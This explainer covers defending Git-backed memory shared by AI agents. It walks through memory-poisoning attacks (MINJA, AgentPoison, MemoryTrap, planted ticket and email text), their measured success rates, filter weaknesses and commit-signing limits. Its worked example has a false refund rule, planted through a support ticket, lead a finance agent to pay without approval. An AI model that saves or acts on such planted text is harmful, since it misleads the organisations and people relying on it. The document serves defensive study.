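# Securing a Git-backed memory shared by AI agents

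## What a Git-backed agent memory is, and what has to be protected

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model reads a task, chooses an action such as running a command or sending a message, and reads the result before choosing again. The model works from a limited span of text, called its context window, and loses that text when the session ends. Agent memory is text that an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. It might hold a customer's preferences, a lesson from a failed deployment, or a rule about which invoices need a second signature.

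Some developers keep this memory as plain text files in a repository under Git, a version control system that records successive states of a set of files. When several agents read and write the same repository, each can pick up what the others have learned, including their mistakes. Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content into agent memory so that it steers later behaviour, and in a shared store that content can reach every agent that reads it. *SMSR* (2026), a paper on defending persistent agent memory, traces the difficulty to the design itself, because an agent becomes more useful by writing down what it encounters and an adversary gets in by the same write path. Removing that path would also stop the memory from learning.

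### The parts of Git that matter here

According to Git's reference documentation, Git stores content as objects. A blob holds the contents of one file. A tree lists the names in a directory and the ID of the object each name refers to. A commit records one state of the whole repository. It contains the ID of the top-level tree, the IDs of its parent commits, an author and a committer with times, and a message. Every ID is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the object's type and contents, so changing a single character changes the ID.

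Because a commit contains the IDs of its tree and its parents, its own ID depends on every file and every earlier commit. If someone alters one word in an entry from March, the blob gets a new ID, which changes the IDs of the tree, the March commit and every commit that descends from it. Anyone who recorded the latest commit ID before the change can detect the rewriting. But the hash doesn't prove who wrote the content, because the author field is text that the committing program fills in.

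Git objects never change after they are created, but a ref, which is a name such as a branch that points to one commit, can be moved. The Git project's handbook describes a branch as a simple pointer that one command (`git update-ref`) can create or move. Whoever can move the `main` branch decides what every reader of `main` gets, without changing any existing object. Git logs these moves in the reflog, but each copy of the repository keeps its own reflog and does not share it. The hash chain therefore protects the content of a history but not the choice of which history is current.

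A merge combines separate lines of work in a commit with two or more parents. Git automatically combines changes made in different places, but stops with a conflict where both sides changed the same lines. Agents normally work in a clone, a full copy of the repository; they push their commits to a central copy and pull other agents' commits from it. The central copy is often on a forge, a service such as GitHub or GitLab that hosts Git repositories and enforces rules on them. The forge adds accounts, permissions and pull requests. A pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another, which people or programs can read, discuss and approve before the merge. Git itself has no approval step, so without a rule on the server, anyone who can push to a branch can change it without approval.

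### How an entry travels in Letta's Context Repositories

Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, rebuilt its coding agent's memory on Git and named the new system Context Repositories. Each agent has its own repository, and Letta's software keeps a working copy as an ordinary folder on whichever machine runs the agent.

According to Letta's *MemFS* documentation, each memory is a Markdown file with a short header giving its name and a description. Files at the top of the folder go into the system prompt, the text the model reads first on every turn. Files in deeper folders stay out of the prompt until the agent finds them through an index file called `MEMORY.md` and opens the ones it needs. There is no vector index by default, and the agent searches its memory with the same tools it uses on other files.

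The agent updates its memory by editing a file, committing the change, and pushing the commit to the copy that Letta hosts. The push makes the edit, which until then exists on only one machine, part of the agent's memory everywhere. Helper agents also write to the memory. One of them, a background process that Letta calls dreaming, rereads recent conversations and saves lessons from them. Each helper works in a worktree, a second working folder on the same repository, so that it does not block the main agent, and then merges its changes back. Letta's *Memory & dreaming* page describes an optional review of these updates, in which the agent checks and revises them in a second background conversation without asking the user for approval.

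Letta's *Shared memory* page describes a separate kind of repository for several agents, which the organisation owns and attaches to as many agents as need it. Each agent's system prompt lists the repository's path and top-level files, and the contents enter the context only when the agent opens them. Tessl's *Managing Shared Memory*, a registry copy of the instruction file that Letta ships to its agents, gives the write procedure. The agent commits its change with a message recording what it learned, what happened, and which conversations, files or links it relied on. After the turn, the software around the model pushes the commit. If another agent pushed first, the software pulls, replays the new commit on top of the other agent's work, and tries once more. The other agents then pull. In this sequence, no second party checks the entry between one agent's commit and another agent's read.

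*Git Context Controller* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same vocabulary for a different purpose, keeping one long task within a limited context window. It gives the agent a folder, `.GCC/`, with a project roadmap in `main.md` and a subfolder for each branch. Each subfolder holds commit summaries, a full log of observations, thoughts and actions, and metadata. The agent calls COMMIT at a milestone, BRANCH to try an alternative, MERGE to fold the result back in, and CONTEXT to reread its history at a chosen level of detail. In the developers' own tests, Claude 4 Sonnet resolved 80.2% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with the full system and 67.2% without structured memory.

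*Lore* (2026), a paper on passing knowledge between coding agents, classes the controller as a scratchpad for a single session. But Wu and colleagues claim that it lets an agent on another machine, running a different model, resume where its predecessor stopped. If people use it that way, `main.md` is the vulnerable file, because it lies outside the branch folders and all branches share it. A false line there reaches work that the branches otherwise keep separate.

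### What Git buys, and what it costs

Letta chose Git for practical reasons. Files work with every existing tool, and worktrees let several helpers write at once and merge their changes later. Guo (2026), in *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle*, argues for Git on the grounds of trust. In Rekal, the memory tool that Guo builds, a session's record can enter the shared history only if the code from that session reached the default branch. Acceptance therefore depends on review, automated tests and the merge, not on the model's judgment of its own work. This works best for memory about code. A rule about refunds, for example, has no test suite, so any check on it has to come from elsewhere.

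*GitOfThoughts* (Shekar, H S and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether using Git as memory reduces an agent's accuracy. The system saves each scored step of an agent's reasoning as a commit and retrieves past steps by searching the repository. The experiments kept the agent the same and changed only its memory: no memory, a Markdown file, a vector database (which finds entries by similarity of meaning), a graph of linked concepts, and Git. In the first controlled run, every store received the same lessons from a set of study problems, and the agent then attempted new problems from two benchmarks, one in graduate-level science and one in mathematics.

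Git scored 15 percentage points above no memory in an early test with 40 science questions and the memory connected to the full agent. Shekar and colleagues had committed to a larger repeat before reporting this result, and with 98 questions the gain shrank to 1 point. Their largest test used 500 mathematics problems, a model with 7 billion parameters and a memory of 2,000 worked solutions. The table gives the results of this largest test and the time each store took per operation in a smaller run with 40 lessons.

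| Memory | Accuracy | Change against no memory (95% interval) | Write | Read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | | | |
| Markdown file | 66.8% | +0.2 (−2.6 to +3.2) | 0.5 ms | under 0.01 ms |
| Vector database | 68.2% | +1.6 (−1.4 to +4.6) | 30.4 ms | 20.3 ms |
| Git | 65.8% | −0.8 (−4.2 to +2.4) | 15.4 ms | 48.0 ms |

No memory store reliably improved accuracy over an empty one. Only sampling five answers and taking the most common did, adding 3.4 points. Git retrieves no better than the alternatives, but it supplies an auditable history with no measurable loss of accuracy. A real loss is still possible, since the interval includes losses of up to about four points. The models were also small (the largest had 32 billion parameters), and no accuracy test involved several agents sharing a memory.

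Memory did help when the stored case was nearly identical to the new problem, by 12 to 13.5 points for the small model. If that carries over from mathematics to business rules, a false entry will do the most damage when it matches the question almost word for word, and an attacker who knows which question is coming can write it that way. Shekar and colleagues also injected five lessons that contradicted existing ones. Git reported all five as merge conflicts, whereas a script that joined the two memories kept every contradiction without a warning. This depended on keeping one file per topic. When each lesson was in a file named after its own hash, Git merged both versions without reporting a conflict.

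Even in the best layout, a merge conflict arises only if somebody already wrote the opposite, so a false statement on a new topic merges cleanly. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of poisoning attacks, describes memory writes that go straight to storage without validation. A commit by itself records such a write but does not validate it.

A memory's saved history is useful after a bad entry has been written, because it lets the user undo the change. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory, built on a database rather than Git, that takes a snapshot of everything at each write and restores an earlier snapshot when the user asks for it in plain language. After the rollback, every memory read returns the earlier state. Somebody has to notice the bad entry first, though, and the paper doesn't cover effects outside the memory, such as a payment made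 under a false rule, which a rollback does not reverse.

### Three attackers

The weakest attacker is an outsider who has no access to the repository but plants text where an honest agent will read it and save it. *MemPoison* (2026) gives the example of an assistant in a team chat such as Slack that saves facts from the conversation to a shared memory. A message from any member, or from one hijacked account, can then shape what the assistant later tells everyone else. The planted text may be a prompt injection, which the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user, or a false statement that the agent has no reason to doubt.

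A stronger attacker controls one agent and its credentials, either by stealing the credentials or by steering the agent through injected text. The compromised agent can write whatever its credentials allow, in the usual style and with a plausible list of sources. It may also behave well for a long time and earn trust before it starts to write false entries. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), which describes a memory system with defences against poisoning, rates this variant as the hardest to detect. Harmful goals can also come from the agent's own instructions. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers gave agents harmful goals through the system prompt and switched off their memory interface. Some agents passed the goals on to later agents through shared files.

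The third attacker controls the forge or an administrator's account on it. This attacker can switch off branch rules, move refs, create accounts and edit the forge's own logs, but can't alter an old commit without changing its ID. An agent with an existing clone can therefore notice that someone replaced the history. An agent that clones for the first time has no earlier copy to compare against. A hostile commit added on top of the genuine history looks like ordinary work to both agents.

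The usual Git controls cannot verify whether a sentence is true, but they can limit which entries one attacker can change without anyone else's consent and which agents read those entries. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that poison in an isolated agent stays in that agent, while poison in shared state affects every agent downstream. Complete isolation sets the tightest limit but removes the benefit of sharing. Access can instead vary by store and agent. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes, for instance, a store that the whole organisation can read but its agents cannot write to, alongside per-user stores that they can write to. The read-only restriction reduces who can change the organisation's entries without reducing who can read them.

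### Five agents and a refund rule

The running example is an invented company whose five agents share one repository. The agents handle support, finance, purchasing, sales and operations. Each proposes 40 entries a day, 200 in all. At first, every agent can push directly to `main`.

1. An outsider opens a support ticket. Somewhere in a long complaint it mentions that refunds for a certain vendor are already approved and need no further sign-off.
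2. The support agent answers the ticket and saves the statement as a rule in `vendors/refunds.md`. It commits the file and pushes it with its own valid credentials.
3. The finance agent pulls before its next session and receives the new file along with everything else from that day.
4. A refund request for that vendor arrives. The finance agent looks up the vendor, finds the rule, skips the approval step and pays.

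Git works correctly throughout. The hashes match, the author field names the agent that wrote the entry, and the commit message may cite the ticket. The outsider never touched the repository and needed only one entry out of 200. If the same person had stolen the support agent's credentials, they could have written any number of false rules in any file. The administrator's account would have let them do this without using an agent. In the company's setup, any one agent can change every file, and all five read the result.

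## How false entries get in and spread

The false refund rule passed through four stages. The support agent read the ticket and saved the claim in its own words, then the finance agent retrieved the entry and acted on it. An attack can fail at any stage, so researchers measure each one separately. An attack may change few decisions even if agents save nearly every planted text.

### The four stages

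A language model receives its user's request, its standing instructions, web pages, emails and tool results as one sequence of text. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, this is why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data and can't reliably identify which source a statement came from. As a result, the model can treat a customer's claim about company policy as the actual policy.

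The same study distinguishes four ways that text an agent reads can enter its memory. The planted text may command the agent to remember something. The agent may have a standing instruction to save whatever the model judges useful. It may store a summary of a long session. Or it may turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, including any hostile step it took. The support agent saved the refund claim without being commanded to, because it seemed a useful fact about a vendor.

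Agents usually rewrite information when they save it, which hides its origin. For example, a support agent might save "A customer says refunds for this vendor need no approval" as "Refunds for this vendor need no approval." The saved version omits the customer, and with it the reason to doubt the claim. Git correctly records the agent as the author of the sentence, but doesn't record that the customer supplied the claim. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco security researcher Idan Habler calls a broader version of this problem "trust laundering", in which untrusted data mixes with trusted data until it passes for normal reasoning and becomes very hard to trace.

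Rewriting can also remove an attacker's text. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one hostile text in a tool result and followed it through five memory systems. In their first test, four systems kept the text or its meaning in at least about 98% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, which extracts separate facts from each session, kept it in only 61%.

Retrieval decides which entries the next session sees. Many memory systems convert the query $q$ and each entry $m$ into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that place texts with similar meanings close together. They then rank the entries by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

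$$\text{score}(q, m) = \frac{E(q) \cdot E(m)}{\lVert E(q) \rVert \, \lVert E(m) \rVert}$$

The agent receives the few entries with the highest scores. The scoring formula doesn't account for who wrote an entry or whether anyone checked it, so a false rule phrased like the question outranks a true rule phrased differently. Keyword search, which Letta's agents use on their files, doesn't account for these either. Some agents load memory without a search. HERMES, an open-source agent from Nous Research, copies its saved memory into the system prompt when a session starts, so a poisoned entry is present whatever the user asks. Letta loads its top-level memory files the same way.

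A retrieved entry doesn't always change what the agent does. In the first test by Yang and colleagues, the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and did what the attacker wanted in about a quarter of the sessions that retrieved the poison, or 14% with Mem0. But an agent that does act may then save an account of what it did that repeats the false rule. Depending on the memory system, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved poison received at least one of these later copies. The finance agent could save such a note after paying the refund. The next reader would then find two entries that seem to confirm each other, and deleting the original would leave the copy in place.

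### How much access the attacker needs

AgentPoison, an attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, assumes that the attacker can write directly to the agent's memory. According to *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker stores records that tie a trigger phrase to a harmful output, and the records take effect when a later query contains the phrase. The attack demonstrates what such records can do once they are in memory, but not how an outsider could put them there.

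Direct access to the memory is normal in a shared Git store without write restrictions. In the invented company, an attacker could get it with one agent's stolen credentials. Dong and colleagues consider direct access unrealistic, and they are probably right about a well-run private memory.

The MINJA attack needs only an ordinary user's access. The attacker asks a series of questions that lead the agent to produce faulty reasoning and save it as a record of past work. In a medical test, the reasoning replaced one patient with another, so a later question about the first patient returned the second patient's data. The researchers also attacked a shopping agent and an agent that answered multiple-choice questions, with GPT-4 or GPT-4o as the model. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of later questions about the chosen patient, product or term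 triggered the faulty reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57% on one set of medical records to 99% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o.

MINJA assumes that all users of the agent share one memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) objects that the attacker must be able to talk to the agent, which would require stolen credentials. This objection is fair for a personal assistant but weaker for an agent that answers the public, such as the one that handles the company's support tickets.

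Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that the published success rates reflect idealised conditions, in which few legitimate records compete with the poisoned ones. They repeated the medical attack with one pair of patients and 50 variants of the misleading text. When the memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six legitimate entries, those rates fell to 7% and 0%. Giving the model ten retrieved entries instead of three raised them to 38% and 27%.

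The drop is large, but the study is small and its results aren't directly comparable with MINJA's. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, the medical agent's memory already held four legitimate records at the start, and 50 harmless queries arrived in between the attacker's. None of those queries concerned the targeted patient, whereas two of the six entries in the repeat did. The repeat also ranked entries by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another, while the original experiments mainly compared embeddings.

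The MINJA experiments gave mixed results on this point. When the number of harmless queries rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one set of medical records fell from 69% to 31%. On a second medical set it stayed above 80%, and for the shopping agent it barely changed. Together, the two studies suggest that correct entries on the same subject protect an agent better than a large memory does. If nobody has written about a vendor, the memory has no correct entries to counter a false rule about it.

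*InjecMEM* (2026) describes a later attack that needs only one interaction, where MINJA needs several, and targets a whole topic instead of one named term. *MemPoison* reports that earlier attacks fail against memories that select what they store, and presents an attack designed to get past that selection.

### Two studies of attackers who never touch the agent

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* and *When Agents Remember Too Much* both assume an attacker with no access to the agent, like the outsider who opened the support ticket.

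*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B with default memory settings. Its 3,240 test cases put hostile text into material such as emails, files, web pages and calendar entries. After each session, a second model checked whether the memory contained the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase. If it did, the agent received a related question in a follow-up session to test whether its behaviour had changed.

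OpenClaw saved the hostile content in 34% of cases and HERMES in 67%. Saved content changed behaviour in the follow-up session 17% of the time for OpenClaw and 65% for HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each attack type and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* attributes the gap to design. HERMES has looser instructions about what to save, condenses its memory more often, and loads it automatically, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a search. The gap was widest for plausible false statements that contained no command, the same type as the refund rule. OpenClaw saved 8% of them and HERMES saved 65%. These rates come from a single model. In several kinds of task, including email and web browsing, the agents also received the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted,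 a label that a real email would not carry.

Torres and colleagues tested personal assistants that handle email and calendars. They adapted five existing memory designs (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) and ran each with four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini). They first fed each memory five days of simulated office work. They then ran each of 16 attack scenarios five times, and in each run the attacker sent one email or calendar invitation. A successful attack might send messages to the wrong address, leak private information, or get the assistant to act beyond its limits.

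The poison entered memory in about 98% of attempts, and the average activation rate, or how often it later steered the agent, was about 60%. ExpeL, which stores past attempts at tasks, had the lowest activation rates, between 28% and 63% depending on the model. The researchers think the model treats those past attempts as examples rather than established facts. They also tried a standard prompt injection text not adapted to memory. The assistants saved it about as often, but it affected later sessions in at most 17% of cases because later requests seldom retrieved it.

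One study found that poison was saved 34% to 67% of the time, and the other found 98%. Much of the difference probably comes from how much the agents save by default. Most of the assistants stored some version of every message, while OpenClaw is selective. An operator can therefore reduce how often poison gets saved by narrowing what an agent may write.

Yang and colleagues tracked the effects over longer sequences of up to 60 tasks. With a plain hostile text, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs. After a second model repeatedly revised the text using feedback from trial runs, the range rose to between 30% and 71%. Texts tuned against one model also strongly affected three others.

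A well-filled memory weakened the effect here too. In runs where the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the poison influenced at most 5% of later tasks, and none with the Letta memory. But with Memora, another of the five systems, 45% of runs still contained at least one affected task, and even a rare success may matter to a company that pays refunds.

### What the filters missed

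Both studies of indirect attackers tested existing prompt-injection filters. The table gives the results in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* before any retraining. The column for visible signs covers attacks with explicit commands or obvious repetition.

| Filter | Attacks caught, all types | With visible signs | Reading as ordinary content | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
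| PIGuard | 38% | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 84% | 43% | 1% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large model to judge each text, was the best of the filters but missed more than half of the attacks that read like ordinary facts or records. Retraining or adapting the filters to detect memory poisoning improved two of them modestly and made PromptArmor slightly worse.

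Torres and colleagues found the same weakness using different texts. DataFilter caught none of their attacks. PromptArmor, running on a ChatGPT model, caught 85% of those written as orders but only 6% of those written as polite information. Their own defence, AM-Sentry, uses a model to score each candidate entry for source, potential harm and other properties before it enters memory. In its strictest form, it let through 15% of poisoned entries with three of the four models, but 77% with Llama. Adding a second check on retrieved entries reduced attack success to below 12% on average for the three models and to 20% for Llama, with little loss of usefulness in the researchers' own tests. They did not test attacks written specifically to evade the defence.

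A model used to judge memory entries can give poisoned ones high trust scores. Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate entry a trust score based partly on a model's assessment. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates that reached it, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 entries, 54 of them poisoned. All 82 had the maximum score, so no score cut-off could have removed the poisoned entries without removing the rest.

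### MemoryTrap and the evidence of real attacks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps notes about its user and projects in memory files on the user's computer. Researchers at Cisco found that an attacker could rewrite those notes by hiding code in a software package. When a developer asks the agent to set up a project from an outside source, the agent offers to install the packages the project needs. If the developer approves, the hidden code runs with the developer's permissions. It overwrites the memory files of every project on the machine, along with a setting that feeds text to the agent before each prompt.

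The version the researchers examined loaded the first 200 lines of a memory file into the system prompt, where the model treated them as rules from its user. In the demonstration, the poisoned agent recommended storing a secret access key in the project's source code and gave no warning. The poisoned memory persisted across projects, new sessions and restarts. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, an article by a Cisco researcher for the software security organisation OWASP, calls the method MemoryTrap.

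Cisco reported the problem to Anthropic, which removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50 of Claude Code. The fix lowered the authority of the memories but did not prevent other programs from changing them. According to Cisco, Anthropic fully trusts the user of the machine, deliberately lets scripts that run as that user edit settings and memories, and leaves users to vet the packages they install.

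MemoryTrap skips the first two stages because the package's code, rather than the agent, writes the false entry. A filter on what the agent saves would therefore have missed it. Cisco's account demonstrates MemoryTrap spreading across sessions and projects on one machine. It names insecure advice reaching teammates as a possible consequence but does not demonstrate it, and it reports no test with helper agents. The introduction to the Help Net Security interview goes further than this evidence, referring to a single poisoned memory object spreading across sessions, users and helper agents.

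MemoryTrap was a demonstration by researchers, like all the attacks described so far. Evidence of real attacks is thinner. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* refers to real-world incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, citing reports by security researchers, but gives no number of victims or account of losses. Torres and colleagues cite a June 2026 case in which hackers took over Instagram accounts by deceiving Meta's support chatbot. They use it to show that attackers can manipulate an agent with false information, not as an example of poisoned memory. None of these references describes criminals poisoning a memory that several agents share.

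### From one agent's memory to a shared store

None of the success rates above was measured in a store shared by several agents. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* excludes memory shared by several users. Torres and colleagues gave each assistant a private memory, and Yang and colleagues followed one agent's memory at a time. The MINJA experiments and their repeat come closer, because one user's input could affect another user's answer, but a single agent still wrote and read every record.

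Other work does show hostile content moving between agents. Sunil and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Men and colleagues in which malicious instructions spread through shared memory in a multi-agent system. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes self-copying prompts that spread as each email assistant forwarded them to its contacts. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies similar attacks across different agent platforms in controlled environments. These results make spread through a shared repository plausible, but they don't give a rate for the company's five agents.

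Agents are probably more likely to act on a false entry in a shared store than in private memory, partly because more of them read it. If each of five agents independently had a 10% chance of acting on an entry, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The figure would be lower for agents that run the same model, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Sharing also exposes agents to text they would not otherwise read. For example, if a finance agent doesn't read support tickets, an outsider who submits one can reach that agent only through the store.

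Other effects could lower the rate. Five agents write more entries than one, so more entries may compete with the false one for retrieval. Agents with different jobs may also have less use for each other's entries. Yang and colleagues tested something similar by giving one agent a mixture of office, travel, banking and chat tasks. In four of the five memory systems, poison aimed at one kind of task also influenced other kinds, but less often. Having different jobs would help less against the refund rule, which enters through support work but concerns a finance decision and closely matches the finance agent's question.

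## Commit signing: what a signature proves about a memory

Git doesn't verify a commit's author field, so an attacker with the sales agent's credentials could commit a refund rule under the finance agent's name. Changing the name takes two `git config` commands. Commit signing is the standard defence. The signer uses a secret private key to compute a signature for a particular text, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed that text.

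### What Git signs

Git's manual page on signature formats describes the procedure. Git assembles the commit object and passes it to an outside program such as GnuPG. The program returns a signature, and Git inserts it into the object under a header named `gpgsig`. A signed commit for the refund rule would look like this, with the IDs and the signature shortened:

```
tree 7c1e...
parent 04b8...
author Support Agent <support@example.com> 1791363600 +0000
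committer Support Agent <support@example.com> 1791363600 +0000
gpgsig -----BEGIN SSH SIGNATURE-----
 ...
 -----END SSH SIGNATURE-----

Record refund rule for vendor
```

The signature covers everything in the commit object except the `gpgsig` header. The object contains the tree and parent IDs but not the wording of the rule, so the support agent's signature covers the entire store at that moment, including entries the agent never read. A program has to compare the commit's tree with its parent's to find out what the agent contributed. The signature doesn't cover the branch name, so someone who can move `main` can point it at an older signed commit without invalidating any signature.

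### Author, committer and signer

A commit names an author, credited with writing the change, and a committer, credited with creating that commit object. The signer is whoever used the key. The example in Git's manual has three different names: the author is A U Thor, the committer is C O Mitter, and the signer is Eris Discordia. GnuPG still reports a good signature, though it warns that nothing shows the key belongs to its supposed owner.

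A verifier needs a list of which key belongs to which agent, and a rule that the signer must match the author. Without that rule, a compromised support agent can name the finance agent as author and sign with its own valid key. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, GitHub marks a commit "Verified" if its signature is valid, but "Partially verified" if the author is not the committer and has turned on an option called vigilant mode, which is off by default.

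Coding agents often add a credit line such as `Co-authored-by` to the commit message. Any committer can put any text in that line, as Morrison (2026) points out in *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers*, a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Signing the commit makes a false credit line traceable to the signer, but doesn't prove that the line is true.

### OpenPGP, SSH and gitsign

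An OpenPGP key, usually made with GnuPG, can have an expiry date, and its owner can revoke it. SSH keys are easier to generate but have neither feature, as GitHub notes, so whoever keeps the list of accepted keys has to remove a stolen one by hand. An agent that already logs in to the forge with an SSH key can also sign with it. This is convenient, but a thief who copies the key can then both push and sign.

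Gitsign, a tool from the open-source project Sigstore, replaces the long-lived key with a login:

1. The signer logs in through an identity provider, such as the company's single sign-on.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to that identity.
3. Gitsign signs the commit and stores the certificate in it.
4. A verifier checks the signature and also looks for an entry in Rekor, Sigstore's log, which shows that the certificate was valid when the signer used it.

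The last step is necessary because the certificate will usually have expired by the time anyone checks. The example in Sigstore's documentation shows the signer's email address and the result of the Rekor check. Chainguard, a software security company, adds that automated workflows can sign with their own identity, so an agent need not store a lasting secret. The company then has no key to revoke and would disable the agent's login instead. Morrison objects that the identity now depends on whoever runs the login, and that moving to another provider means establishing it again.

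According to Sigstore's *Gitsign FAQ*, GitHub doesn't mark these signatures as verified because it doesn't trust Sigstore's certificate authority and because its standard certificate check treats the expired certificate as invalid. GitHub's rule requiring signed commits blocks every commit that GitHub can't verify, so a company that uses gitsign would have to leave the rule off and run its own check.

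Revoking a key does not change the marks on old commits either. GitHub announced in *Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview* (2024) that it would store a permanent record when it first verifies a commit, so the commit stays "Verified" even if the key later expires or its owner revokes it. This makes sense when an employee leaves, but it also means that poison signed with a stolen key keeps its mark. Morrison recommends that verifying software warn about every commit signed with a key revoked after a theft. GitHub's record does help a company that knows when the theft happened to pick out the commits that arrived afterwards, because a thief can write any date into a commit but can't change the time GitHub verified it.

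### Who holds the agents' keys

In the simplest setup, all five of the company's agents share one key. A valid signature then shows only that one of them, or someone who stole the key, made the commit. If someone copies the key and the company notices ten days later, all 2,000 entries from that period are suspect, and revoking the key stops every agent from signing.

With one key per agent, the same theft puts 400 entries in doubt and stops one agent. The signature also distinguishes the support agent from the finance agent, which helps the company trace where a rule came from. However, the company has to register and replace five keys, and check that each agent signs only under its own name.

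Giving each session its own key limits the damage further. If each agent ran four sessions a day, a stolen session key would cover about ten entries. But the company would create 7,300 keys a year and have to keep every public key for as long as it wanted to check old entries. Gitsign avoids most of this work because each commit contains its own certificate. The certificate names the identity that logged in, though, so five agents sharing one login are no easier to tell apart than five agents sharing one key. A thief who steals the login can also get a new certificate whenever the old one expires.

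In all of these arrangements, the key may be stored where the agent can read it. Morrison advises moving it into a separate signing service or a hardware device, which receives the data to sign and returns only the signature. Neither the agent nor malicious code running with its permissions can then copy the key.

The agent still has to get 40 entries a day signed with nobody watching. If an attacker steers the agent, it sends the false rule to the signing service like any other entry and gets a valid signature, without the attacker needing the key. The service does limit the attacker to signing only while they control the agent or its access to the service. It can also keep a log of signing requests that the agent cannot edit.

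Neither human approval nor filtering is likely to close this gap. The company could require a person to approve each signature on the hardware device, but at 200 approvals a day that person would probably stop reading the requests. If the service instead refused text that looks suspicious, it would depend on the kind of filter that missed nearly all the politely worded attacks in the tests by Torres and colleagues.

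### Signatures after a merge, squash or rebase

An ordinary merge leaves the agents' commits and signatures in place and adds a merge commit, which needs its own signature. A squash replaces several commits with one new commit, so the agents' signatures disappear from the branch. A rebase copies each commit onto a new parent. This changes the parent ID, so the old signature no longer matches and somebody has to sign the copy again. If a different agent or person runs the rebase, the new signature is theirs, but the author field still names the original agent.

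Rebases can be routine in a shared memory. Letta, for example, replays an agent's commit when another agent has pushed first. The software around the model would have to sign the commit again after each replay, or busy periods would produce commits without valid signatures.

Forges can also drop signatures. When a user chooses "Rebase and merge" on a pull request, GitHub creates modified copies of the commits and can't sign them, because it has no access to the committer's private key. GitHub suggests rebasing locally and pushing the result.

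Deleting a bad entry from the history does the most damage to signatures. GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.56.0?* (2026) describes a new command, `git history drop`, which removes one commit and rebases all its descendants. If the false refund rule were 30 days old and each entry had its own commit, about 6,000 later commits would lose their original signatures. A revert, which adds a commit that undoes the old one, leaves the existing signatures intact.

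Morrison proposes to avoid the problem by signing only the tree hash, which stays the same when a rebase leaves the files unchanged. In a shared store, the hash often changes because replaying a commit on top of another agent's push adds that agent's new files to the tree, and the signature then fails.

Signing only the tree also weakens the signature, because the same signature is valid on any commit with that tree, even if the history differs. The draft acknowledges this limitation. Suppose the company deletes the refund rule, and someone with write access then commits the earlier state of the store again. The support agent's old signature would be valid on the new commit. The draft offers an optional log entry that ties a signature to one commit, but this means depending on an outside log.

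### What "Verified" means when the forge signs

When someone merges or squashes a pull request on GitHub's website, GitHub creates the new commit and signs it with its own key. The commit appears as "Verified" even if none of the agents' original commits were signed. In this case, the mark shows that GitHub made the commit for a logged-in account. A verifier who wants to know which agent wrote the entry has to check the signer's identity, because the mark alone doesn't show it.

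Bots can get the same mark without managing a key. GitHub verifies a bot's commit if the request is authenticated as that bot and includes no custom author, committer or signature details. This prevents a bot from getting the mark on a commit that names another bot as author. But the mark then depends on the bot's login, so anyone who steals its access token can create commits with its mark.

GitHub's own coding agent works in a similar way. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced in April 2026 that the agent signs every commit it makes and that these commits appear as "Verified". Before that, the agent couldn't work in repositories that require signed commits. *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that each commit names Copilot as the author and the human who assigned the task as co-author. A line in the commit message links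 to the full session log. The link identifies the session without a separate key for each one, and an investigator can read the log to find out why the agent made a change.

GitHub presents its "Verified" mark as a reason to trust that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it. Both can be true even if the agent made the commit after reading a planted instruction.

### SHA-1 and the move to SHA-256

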